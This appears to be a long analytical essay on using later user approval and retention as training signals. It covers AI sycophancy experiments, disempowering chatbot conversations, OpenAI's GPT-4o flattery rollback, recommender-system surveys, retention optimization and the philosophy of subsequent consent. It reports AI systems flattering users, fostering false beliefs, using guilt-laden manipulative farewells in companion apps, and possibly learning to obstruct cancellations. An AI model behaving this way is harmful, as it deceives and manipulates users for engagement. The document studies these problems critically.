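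In the live experiment, the comparison version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat people's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever they had done. The difference in ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of being condemned, and the difference in willingness to apologize may partly reflect pressure from this version. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is a useful check because it included a neutral AI as well as a challenging one, and about half of the participants still chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

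People also didn't seem to notice the bias. Some participants called the AI objective, fair or honest, about as often when it had flattered them as when it had criticized them. This makes the ratings hard for developers to correct, because users who think they received an impartial opinion have no reason to rate it lower.

People may have given higher ratings because they enjoy agreement, in which case the AI didn't change their standards. Or the conversation may have convinced them that they were right, which made them think better of advice that agreed with them. In the second case, the reply influenced the judgment used to score it, as under the final-preference objective. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because participants rated the AI only once, after it had replied. The experiments also included no follow-up a month later on whether the friendship had survived.

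### Ratings of conversations that people regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in real conversations with Claude. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really hers, or with actions that don't fit her values. Examples include Claude telling a user that her partner is a narcissist and writing her break-up message. Even the most common severe kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. But roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases.

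Sharma and colleagues took their ratings from more than 500,000 conversations that users had submitted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The above-average share of thumbs-up mentioned earlier appeared for all three kinds of potentially disempowering conversation and across subjects. Users in such conversations usually ask for what the AI gives them, such as a verdict on a partner or a message to copy. So the good ratings may reflect a lasting wish to hand over certain decisions, as the researchers acknowledge, and needn't mean that the AI had changed anyone.

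The ratings become more informative in the few conversations where something visibly went wrong. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but far below average when they had acted against their own values. Users who had acted against their values often knew it, since the researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret. They had sent the message the AI wrote, seen how the other person reacted and come back to complain, so their ratings were already a kind of hindsight feedback. Most of the users who had acted on a false belief, however, still held it.

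A thumbs-down is therefore much better at catching harm that people have recognized than harm they haven't. This limits what a developer can learn by waiting. Someone who sends a bad message can learn it was bad from the other person's reaction, but someone who believes a theory about secret surveillance may never accept any evidence against it.

In the December sample, about 0.018% of conversations (roughly 270) showed signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values, and about 0.048% (roughly 720) showed signs of distorted beliefs that the user had adopted. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and would miss anyone who regretted a message but never mentioned it to Claude, or mentioned it in a new conversation.

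The comparison of ratings has weaknesses too. People choose whether to send feedback, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show that a user liked the help with her CV but disliked the advice about her sister. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Cheng and colleagues' experiments help here because they assigned the AI's behaviour at random. They also found that people preferred the flattering version.

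### What developers do with the ratings

Developers combine raw ratings with other signals, so the ratings needn't directly determine a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each 32 times, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the top answer from a larger set didn't much change how common disempowering replies were.

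This is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, since a model of those ratings alone might have favoured such replies, but the preference model didn't discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes labelled nearly identical answers differently, which could hide a modest effect.

OpenAI got the balance between reward signals wrong in the GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. As quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to the reward were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible, and it fits the low ratings from Claude users who regretted their messages. But using both ratings also rewards the model for every thumbs-up, which it can earn by flattering the user.

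The checks before release had much the same gap. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers were told to focus on tone and style but not explicitly to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's automated evaluations didn't catch it. The main remaining check was the approval of trial users, which the model had already learned to get during training.

OpenAI first responded, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by promising to revise how it collects feedback and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues also suggest training on long-term outcomes, and having the assistant check in with users from time to time. A check-in might reach someone who regretted a message and never came back to say so. It would be less useful for users who still believe what the AI told them, because they would probably report that the conversation had helped.

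## Later satisfaction surveys in recommender systems

Video and social media platforms were surveying users about what they had just seen long before OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These platforms use recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each person sees and their order. Most of these systems rank items mainly by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will interact with an item, such as by clicking on it, liking it or watching it to the end.

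*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) explains why YouTube added surveys. By 2011 YouTube knew that people often clicked on videos that weren't what their titles suggested, so in 2012 it began to count how long they watched. Views immediately fell by 20%. But people can also watch for hours and regret it, so YouTube introduced "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. If everyone watches to the end, a ten-minute video that 30% of viewers rate that highly earns an average of 3 minutes of valued watchtime, while a six-minute video that 70% rate that highly earns 4.2 minutes.

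### From a few answers to a ranking for everyone

Most people never rate most of what they watch, so a platform can't rank videos directly by survey answers. It asks a small random sample of users about videos they have seen. It then trains a model on the answers, as in RLHF, to predict what any user would say about any video, and adds the prediction to the video's ranking score.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the core of a typical ranking score as a weighted sum of predictions, often with hundreds of adjustments. A version with only two predictions is

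score = P(click) + w × P(satisfied),

where w is the weight that the platform gives to predicted satisfaction.

| Video | P(click) | P(satisfied) | Score with w = 0 | Score with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Bicycle repair | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Ranking by clicks alone puts the gossip video first. The two videos tie when the weight w is 0.5, and the repair video ranks first when w is higher.

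The review by Cunningham and colleagues grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the platforms said they already used item-level surveys, which ask about one post or video. User-level surveys ask about the whole platform over a session, a week or longer.

The wording of an item-level survey partly determines what the system optimizes. Facebook has asked whether a post was "worth your time", which the review calls a low bar because people say yes whether they found the post somewhat or very worthwhile. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out by offering options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures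 of misinformation. A platform that tests enough wordings can find one that supports a decision it already wanted to make.

### Effects on satisfaction and engagement

When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over a 15-day test. In 2022, Facebook tried a model that predicted which posts people would dislike, trained on data such as clicks on the X that hides a post. Answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%. This improvement is easier to trust because the model wasn't trained on those answers.

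Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives the most detailed recent results. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the Reel, or short video, they just watched matches their interests. It reduces the answers to two categories and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions about each user and video. Meta then modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and moves those with a low one down.

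Meta tested the new ranking on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Satisfaction and engagement therefore don't always conflict. Meta also reports that more users came back, but gives no figure and doesn't say how long the test ran. Two years earlier, several platforms had told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that others did not. The researchers found no clear public evidence either way.

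Other teams have asked users different questions. Deng and Xiong (2024), at TikTok, used surveys in the feed to learn about bad experiences, because ranking systems receive far more positive signals than negative ones. In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked users whether they intended to return to the platform for similar content. Users answer by predicting their own behaviour, so someone could say yes about videos she wishes she didn't watch.

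### When predictions differ from answers

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explained only about 4% of the variation. If half of all answers are positive and the model's probabilities are accurate on average, most of its predictions will lie between about 40% and 60%, as in the table above. The platform must then choose between giving the predictions a small weight, which changes little, and a large weight, which also magnifies the model's mistakes.

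Meta's model outperformed the rules it replaced, but those rules were a weak baseline. Its accuracy was 71.5%, up from 59.5%. Users confirmed 63.2% of the videos it labelled as matching their interests, up from 48.3%, and it found 66.1% of all the matches, up from 45.4%. These figures imply that about 39% of answers were positive, so a model that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules.

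Ranking videos by predicted satisfaction can also make the prediction less accurate, because the videos at the top include those that the model overrates. Suppose the model predicts that each of a hundred videos will satisfy 80% of viewers. It is right about ninety of them, but the other ten satisfy only 20%, so the real average is 74%. If creators notice that the overrated type ranks well and make more of it, until it is half of the total, the real average falls to 50% while the model still predicts 80%.

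Creators do respond to rankings in this way. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators based mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a substantial share of its most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied and reposted content that had already drawn high engagement.

YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training to compare them with the model's predictions. As long as YouTube keeps collecting new answers, this should reveal a gap between predicted and actual satisfaction among people who answer surveys. It has published no figures from this comparison. Meta's test is also somewhat reassuring, since people's real ratings rose and not just the predicted ones.

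Even a system that perfectly predicts people's survey answers will reproduce the faults in those answers. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video that claims the earth is flat. It therefore has human evaluators judge whether news and science videos are reliable, and lets those judgments override satisfaction.

### What users say they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, avoided prediction errors by asking users directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

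Surveyed Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users clearly preferred it. The political tweets it selected were much angrier, and its tweets left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

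Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on the survey. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if indifferent, and kept the top ten of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed didn't significantly change how users felt about either side.

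Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. The resulting feed contained much less of that hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side. This worked because many tweets had the same score, so the researchers could apply a second standard without overriding anyone's survey answers.

The simulation had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. With a larger pool, a platform might find civil tweets from political opponents that users would welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. They judged tweets on the spot, so the study shows what people want to see while thinking about it, which may differ from what they would be glad to have seen a year later.

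### Who answers and who has left

Likes and comments come disproportionately from a small group of very active people. Surveying random users avoids this problem, but users can ignore a survey. If half of all users are satisfied, and satisfied users answer 10% of the time while dissatisfied ones answer 5%, two thirds of the answers will be positive.

If this happens equally with every video, it doesn't change which videos rank higher on satisfaction. The order changes if, for example, people annoyed by a video tend to swipe past both the video and the survey. Meta weights its answers to correct for who gets asked and who responds. Weighting is necessary because Meta samples from viewing sessions, so someone who opens the app ten times a day has more chances to be asked than someone who opens it once. But Meta can only weight by characteristics it has recorded, so if people who skip the survey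 are unhappier than otherwise similar people who answer it, weighting can't correct for the difference. Meta lists reducing survey bias among its remaining tasks.

People who have left the platform can't answer a survey in its feed. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app, 400 of them leave within six months, and 360 of the remaining 600 say that it has improved their lives. The company can report that 60% of its users are better off. If none of those who left would agree, the figure for everyone who started is 36%. If the company then makes a change that helps nobody and drives away another 100 unhappy users, its survey result rises to 72%.

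Dropout can also distort an experiment. Randomly assigning people to two rankings makes the groups similar at the start, but if one ranking drives away more unhappy people, the surveys at the end compare different kinds of people. In a short test, an item-level survey of a random session is less affected, because few people have had time to leave.

### Surveys about months of use

User-level surveys can cover harms that no single video causes, but their results barely change when the ranking does. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with a group that kept the old ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%,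 but general well-being didn't change.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000. A small average can also hide larger effects, since an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

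Training on these answers would be even harder, because each one covers thousands of videos and doesn't show which of them helped. Companies can realistically use the answers to decide whether to keep a product or a major change, while training the ranking system on quicker signals.

OpenAI proposed judging Sora, its app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, launched on 30 September 2025, by how users felt about it in hindsight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. If most users didn't feel this way, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the service. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI added that the app would periodically ask users about their well-being and offer to adjust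 their feed.

The survey answers may never have affected the ranking. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals that the feed might use, such as likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something. The list doesn't include survey answers or well-being, but OpenAI presents it as a set of examples, so it may have used other signals.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the app became unavailable on 26 April. At the time of the announcement, no member of the public had been using the app for as long as six months, so OpenAI couldn't yet have carried out the test as Altman described it. It doesn't seem to have published a result since.

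OpenAI gave different reasons for closing Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products, and downloads had fallen by 45% by January. "It's always about compute," Altman said in a podcast interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026), which covers the same interview, reports that Altman closed the app to avoid adding the addictive features it would have needed to succeed commercially. If so, he made the decision in users' interests, but not as a result of asking them.

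### Comparing with a life nobody observed

To answer Altman's question, the user has to imagine an inaction baseline, which here is life without Sora. She may remember laughing at the videos, but she has no memory of what she would have done with those evenings otherwise.

Her expectations may also have adapted to the feed, so that her ratings no longer reflect an earlier improvement or a slow decline. This could partly explain why user-level satisfaction is so hard to move, although the changes may also have mattered little to people. Cunningham and colleagues report no test that measured expectations separately. The experiment in which a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with human company suggests that such expectations can shift within three weeks.

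Adaptation makes Meta's results harder to interpret as well. People with the new ranking gave higher ratings, but the different videos they had been watching may have changed their interests as well as matched them. Meta reports no ratings of the same videos by both groups, so the outcome term and the evaluator term can't be separated. Milli and colleagues mention a similar problem with their chronological feed, since Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom people followed.

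Researchers can estimate how users would have fared without a product by taking it away from some of them at random. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts. Such an experiment measures only the average effect, so individuals can't learn from it whether they are better off, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine life without the product. Sora was invitation-only at first, so OpenAI could easily have run a similar experiment by sending out some invitations at random.

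## Whether users come back as a measure of value

Retention, the share of users who return, counts people who have deleted an app and can no longer answer its surveys. A platform can observe whether each user returns, so it doesn't have to estimate most users' responses from a small sample, as it would with a survey.

People also decide whether to return after they have used the product, whereas they click on a misleading title before they know what the video contains. Suppose a platform recommends one video per session. A person clicks on clickbait 30% of the time and on honest videos 20% of the time, but she comes back after only 50% of her sessions with clickbait, compared with 70% of her sessions with honest videos. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait. But before she leaves for good, she averages 2 sessions and 0.6 clicks with clickbait, compared with 3.3 sessions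 and 0.67 clicks with honest videos. Even a platform whose only goal is clicks would do better with honest videos if it counted clicks over enough future sessions.

### Training a system to bring people back

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe how the Chinese video app Kuaishou trained its recommender system to do this. If T_i is the time between the end of a user's session i and the start of her next one, the system tries to minimize

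Σ γ^(i−1) T_i, summed over all her sessions,

with γ set to 0.95. Eight existing models predict how she will respond to each video, for example whether she will like it or watch it for long. At each request the system gives each prediction a weight between 0 and 4, and the app shows her the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

The reward arrives hours or days late, and much of it doesn't depend on the videos, because people open the app more on some days than on others. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual return time by a predicted one and cap the result at 3. If the predicted return time is one day, the system's penalty for that session is the same whether it drives a user away for good or keeps her away for three days. They also train separate policies for heavy and light users, so that heavy users don't dominate the training.

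To speed up learning, they add a reward for watch time and interactions such as likes and comments, which tend to be higher when people return sooner. This brings back the engagement measures that retention was supposed to replace. In the live system, retention and the added reward had equal weight in the target.

Kuaishou tested the system on randomly chosen users against a standard method of tuning the same weights. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, which is a lot of people on a platform of this size. The share of users returning the next day rose by 0.053%, and the share returning after a week by 0.063%. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction, but they report no separate measure of whether users were better off.

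Their reward also favours frequent checking. Someone who looks at the app every half hour has far shorter gaps between sessions than someone who watches for an hour each evening, although both return every day.

Some newer systems aim at more immediate targets. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest (2025), in *RecoMind*, used the company's existing recommendation models to simulate users and trained a system to improve satisfaction over a whole session. It outperformed ordinary recommenders on that target, but the target doesn't include whether users come back. Another Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), uses an early signal of later return. It links the images people save to their later visits to see them again, and ranks images partly by how likely they are to bring people back.

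Chatbot developers have used early signals too. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues trained a model to predict from a reply whether the user would keep talking. Their companion chatbot then wrote several replies and sent the one the model scored highest. Retention among new users rose by more than 30%, a far larger gain than Kuaishou's, though from a weak starting point. But a chatbot can prolong a conversation just by ending every reply with a question.

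### Value and habit in the same visit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may want more, or may hope that somebody will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has a considered side, which decides whether to visit, and an impulsive side, which can keep her there. Each item is worth v to her considered side while she is still interested, and after each item she stays interested with probability q. The time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive side so much that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average,

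items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't visit. The table shows what happens as content becomes more moreish, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75.

| Moreishness, p | Items per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | She stops visiting | 0 |

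A platform that maximizes time spent will raise p to 0.8, where she gets nothing from the visit. Retention would not reveal the decline before that point, since she returns as reliably at p = 0.75 as at p = 0, even though she gets only a quarter of the value. Her return shows only that a visit is worth more to her than the alternative. A platform with many users would see some warning signs, because users with better alternatives would leave at lower values of p. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for sessions that get longer while the number of users falls.

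The model is generous to retention in one respect, because the considered side makes every decision to visit. Anyone who has opened an app without meaning to will doubt this. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, let impulse cause return visits as well, but assume that its effect fades faster. The rate at which a user visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ], summed over her past visits t′.

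Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. Each past visit leads on average to α₁ more visits through impulse and α₂ through value. The effect of impulse fades faster, so its decay rate β₁ is larger than β₂, the rate for value. In the paper's experiments β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time only 2% of the effect of impulse remained, compared with 37% of the effect of value.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data on the timing of visits could estimate the two effects separately and recommend items by value alone. One condition of the proof is that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, and a recommender that learns from every visit would hardly meet that condition. The researchers tested the method only on artificial data generated by the same model. A more serious problem is that the method identifies value by how long its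 effect lasts, so it would count a habit that lasts for months as value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction.

### Two products with the same retention

Suppose a language course and a video feed both see 60% of their users on any given day. In each case, the chance that a person opens the app today is

a + b × (the share of the past three weeks' days on which she used it).

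The first term is the pull the app would have if she hadn't used it lately, and the second is habit. For the language course, a is 0.54 and b is 0.10. For the video feed, a is 0.18 and b is 0.70. Use settles at 60% for both, because 0.54 + 0.10 × 0.6 and 0.18 + 0.70 × 0.6 both equal 0.6.

Daily averages don't distinguish the two apps, but use immediately after a break would. If the companies paid a random group of users to stay away for three weeks, 54% of them would open the language course on the first day afterwards, and only 18% would open the video feed. The companies would have to measure this soon after the break, because use of both apps would climb back towards 60%.

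Kleinberg and colleagues propose easier ways to get similar information. A platform can ask people how much time they had wanted to spend. In the table above, the user at p = 0.75 wanted four items and consumed seven. The platform can also interrupt the feed to suggest a break, and treat it as a warning if many people leave then. Or it can switch on autoplay and compare how much viewing increases for different kinds of video. If viewing increases much more for celebrity gossip than for science, gossip is probably more moreish.

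A product can be valuable even when people use it out of strong habit. Someone may practise Spanish every morning without thinking about it and be glad she does. One way to find out whether people are glad of a habit is to offer them limits on their own future use, since a person who is happy with her habit has little reason to accept one.

### What happened when people stopped

Researchers have run both kinds of test on social media. In a Facebook experiment Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2020, the median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Afterward, people who had been off Facebook asked for somewhat less to stay off for another four weeks. Several weeks after they were free to return, they were still using it more than a fifth less than the comparison group.

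Part of the original price therefore seems to have come from habit, or from a wrong guess about what life without Facebook would be like. But the price fell only modestly after a month away, which is hard to reconcile with the small improvement in people's well-being during that month. Facebook may give people things that well-being questions don't measure, such as news of their friends. People may also dislike being the only one who isn't on it.

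In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied habit and self-control separately. According to a summary by the Brookings Institution, the 2020 experiment involved about 2,000 adults and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants were paid to cut their use for three weeks, and they continued to use the apps less after the payments ended, as one would expect if using them is partly a habit. Participants who could set limits on their own future screen time used the apps substantially less, which suggests that they had been using them more than they wanted to.

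Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on the model, unlike the participants' choice of limits. Participants also seem to have paid little attention to how today's use would affect tomorrow's, and to have underestimated their lack of self-control. Retention might not show any of this, because someone who cuts her time on an app by a third may still open it every day.

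### Products that users wish didn't exist

People can also have good reasons to return to a product and still be worse off because it exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American college students, who said how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real money depended on their answers. The researchers also said they would carry out a mass deactivation at a university if two thirds of its students signed up. The table shows average answers among active users.

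| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves after the other participants have been paid to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to make it happen. The most common reason they gave for still using the apps was fear of missing out.

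Bursztyn and colleagues define the payment a user would want for quitting an app while others stay as the value to her of the app's existence, minus her utility as a non-user while others stay. The averages imply that being without the app when everyone else has it costs a TikTok user about $79 (55 + 24) and an Instagram user about $53. A company could therefore make people more reluctant to leave by improving its product or by making life worse for those who don't use it. If TikTok made non-users $10 worse off, its users would want $65 to leave instead of $55, even though the app hadn't improved. Bursztyn and colleagues mention Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out anyone in a chat who doesn't have an iPhone.

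The students may not represent users in general. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and a dislike of technology companies could have influenced their answers. But when the researchers asked about map apps in the same way, people on average wanted them to keep existing, so the method doesn't produce negative values for every app.

The tests for habit wouldn't detect this trap. A student who has been off Instagram for three weeks still has good reason to go back if her friends are there, and she may not want a limit on her use. A company that tests a change on a few random users won't find it either, because everyone else stays on the app. The researchers found it only by asking the students about a situation that no single user can choose.

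### When leaving is hard

A chatbot doesn't depend on a user's friends in this way, and she can usually switch to another within minutes. But companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, can make leaving unpleasant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps. Roughly two in five drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint at something the user was about to miss. In experiments, these replies didn't make the conversation more enjoyable, but they increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by making people curious or angry.

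The same replies made people more inclined to give up the app. A system trained on the length of conversations would learn to use them, while one trained on retention over several months might learn to avoid them, if annoyed users do leave. Attachment makes that less certain. A user who has confided in a companion for a year can't easily take that history to another app, so she may put up with treatment that would have driven her away in the first week. In the month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users, those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, though this may be because lonely people used it more.

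A company can also raise retention without changing the product. Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 subscribers want to cancel each month. If the company replaces the cancel button with a phone line and half of those 100 give up, monthly retention rises from 90% to 95% only because 50 people who wanted to leave did not. An AI system that can choose how to respond to cancellation requests could find similar obstacles on its own if its developers rewarded it for retention. Habit-forming designs have begun to carry legal risk, at least in the United States. Brookings (2026) reports that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

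Retention is better evidence of value when leaving is easy, good alternatives exist and habit is weak. A translation tool that needs no account comes close to meeting these conditions, because anyone who dislikes it can use another one next time, whereas a social network that all of a person's friends use is far from meeting them. A developer can test some of these conditions, for instance by making cancellation easier for a random group of users and seeing how many leave. If retention hardly falls, difficulty cancelling wasn't what kept most of them.

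A low return rate isn't always a bad sign. If an assistant helps someone find a job, she stops needing it. A system trained to maximize return visits would have scored higher if it had helped her a little less.

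## Whether later approval justifies what was done

Parents who insist on piano lessons often tell the child that she will thank them later. Even if she does, her thanks may not justify making her take lessons she didn't want. The difficulty is that the lessons may have created the love of music that makes her grateful. Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty, but philosophers have debated whether later approval justifies a decision mostly with parents and doctors in mind.

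### Consent after the fact

Carter, in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), defines paternalism as coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's own good. Such interference seems to violate the person's right to be left alone, but people can give up a right by consenting, and Carter argues that they can do so after the interference. Her critic Van De Veer writes in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979) that she also counts people as consenting if they would consent when asked, or when told a relevant fact. Carter's master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), had already argued that consent doesn't justify the interference if it results from missing information, a logical error or somebody "warping" the person's preferences.

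This theory fits John Stuart Mill's example of an officer who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and, with no time to warn him, pulls him back. The man will presumably consent once he hears about the bridge. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* holds that if he objects instead, any further interference would be wrong, but the rescue was still justified as long as nobody knew he would object.

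An officer might rescue a man, expecting him to approve later, only for lightning to kill the man before he can say anything. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that if we judge people by what they could reasonably expect, the officer acted rightly, as does a surgeon who operates without knowing that somebody faked the patient's consent. An ex post objective rewards the man's actual answer, so it would score the same rescue high or low depending on what he said.

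Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion was inside. You can be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and a person can do that without liking what happened. A survey of user satisfaction therefore doesn't measure whether users consent.

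The hardest case for this theory is a man who has sex with a woman against her will because he expects her not to mind afterwards. This is rape, whatever she says later. Chwang replies that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal often outweighs consent given at another time. Consent given the day before doesn't override a refusal either. But it isn't obvious why sex should be the only exception. Unaffected Bob objects to having his convictions changed, and refusals about a person's convictions seem to deserve special weight too.

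### When the treatment creates the approval

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) discusses an example from John Rawls. A psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards the patient will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can say that the treatment is permissible because she will be glad of it. But if asked why she will be glad, he can only say that he will have treated her, which explains her approval without justifying the treatment.

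Carter's exception for warped preferences presumably covers this patient. But ordinary upbringing also gives children the values by which they later approve of it, and most people don't call that warping. Chwang suggests that a brainwashed person's earlier opinion should count for more than her later one. This doesn't help with children raised in a cult, because they never had an earlier opinion.

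The table lists some ways to state the condition without using a loaded word such as "warping".

| Later approval counts only if… | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| the person would have approved without the treatment | It excludes a musician who loves the piano only because of her lessons. |
| she can defend it with reasons of her own | It includes Bob, who can cite everything he has read about the conspiracy. |
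| it doesn't depend on a factual or logical error | It includes Alice if she knows the risks of her diet and no longer minds them. |
| the treatment worked through her own reasoning | Somebody has to decide which ways of affecting her reasoning are acceptable. |

Howard's view is close to the rule about reasons. She thinks Rawls dismissed the patient's approval too quickly, since the patient may have developed values over time that she can now defend, and every value has some cause. Chwang prefers the rule about reasoning, because brainwashing bypasses a person's rational faculties, but he doesn't settle which other influences do the same. The investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues is a hard case because participants did think about the AI's arguments, but the AI would have defended the opposite ranking just as readily.

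A developer can apply the rule about errors without deciding which influences are legitimate, as long as somebody knows the facts. Unless the developer already has a view of which influences are acceptable, the other rules either exclude ordinary education or allow some cases they should exclude. Developers could let each person decide beforehand which influences to accept. That would protect Bob, but it would also give the earlier self full authority, which was the problem with Charlie's therapy chatbot.

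### Being glad of the wrong choice

A person's later approval may not show that a choice was right, even if nobody misled or manipulated her. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Harman describes a fourteen-year-old girl who is deciding whether to have a child now. If she does, she will love the child and be glad that he exists, and her gladness will be reasonable. But Harman thinks the girl should wait, because she will be better prepared to be a mother later and it will be easier to get a good education first. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too.

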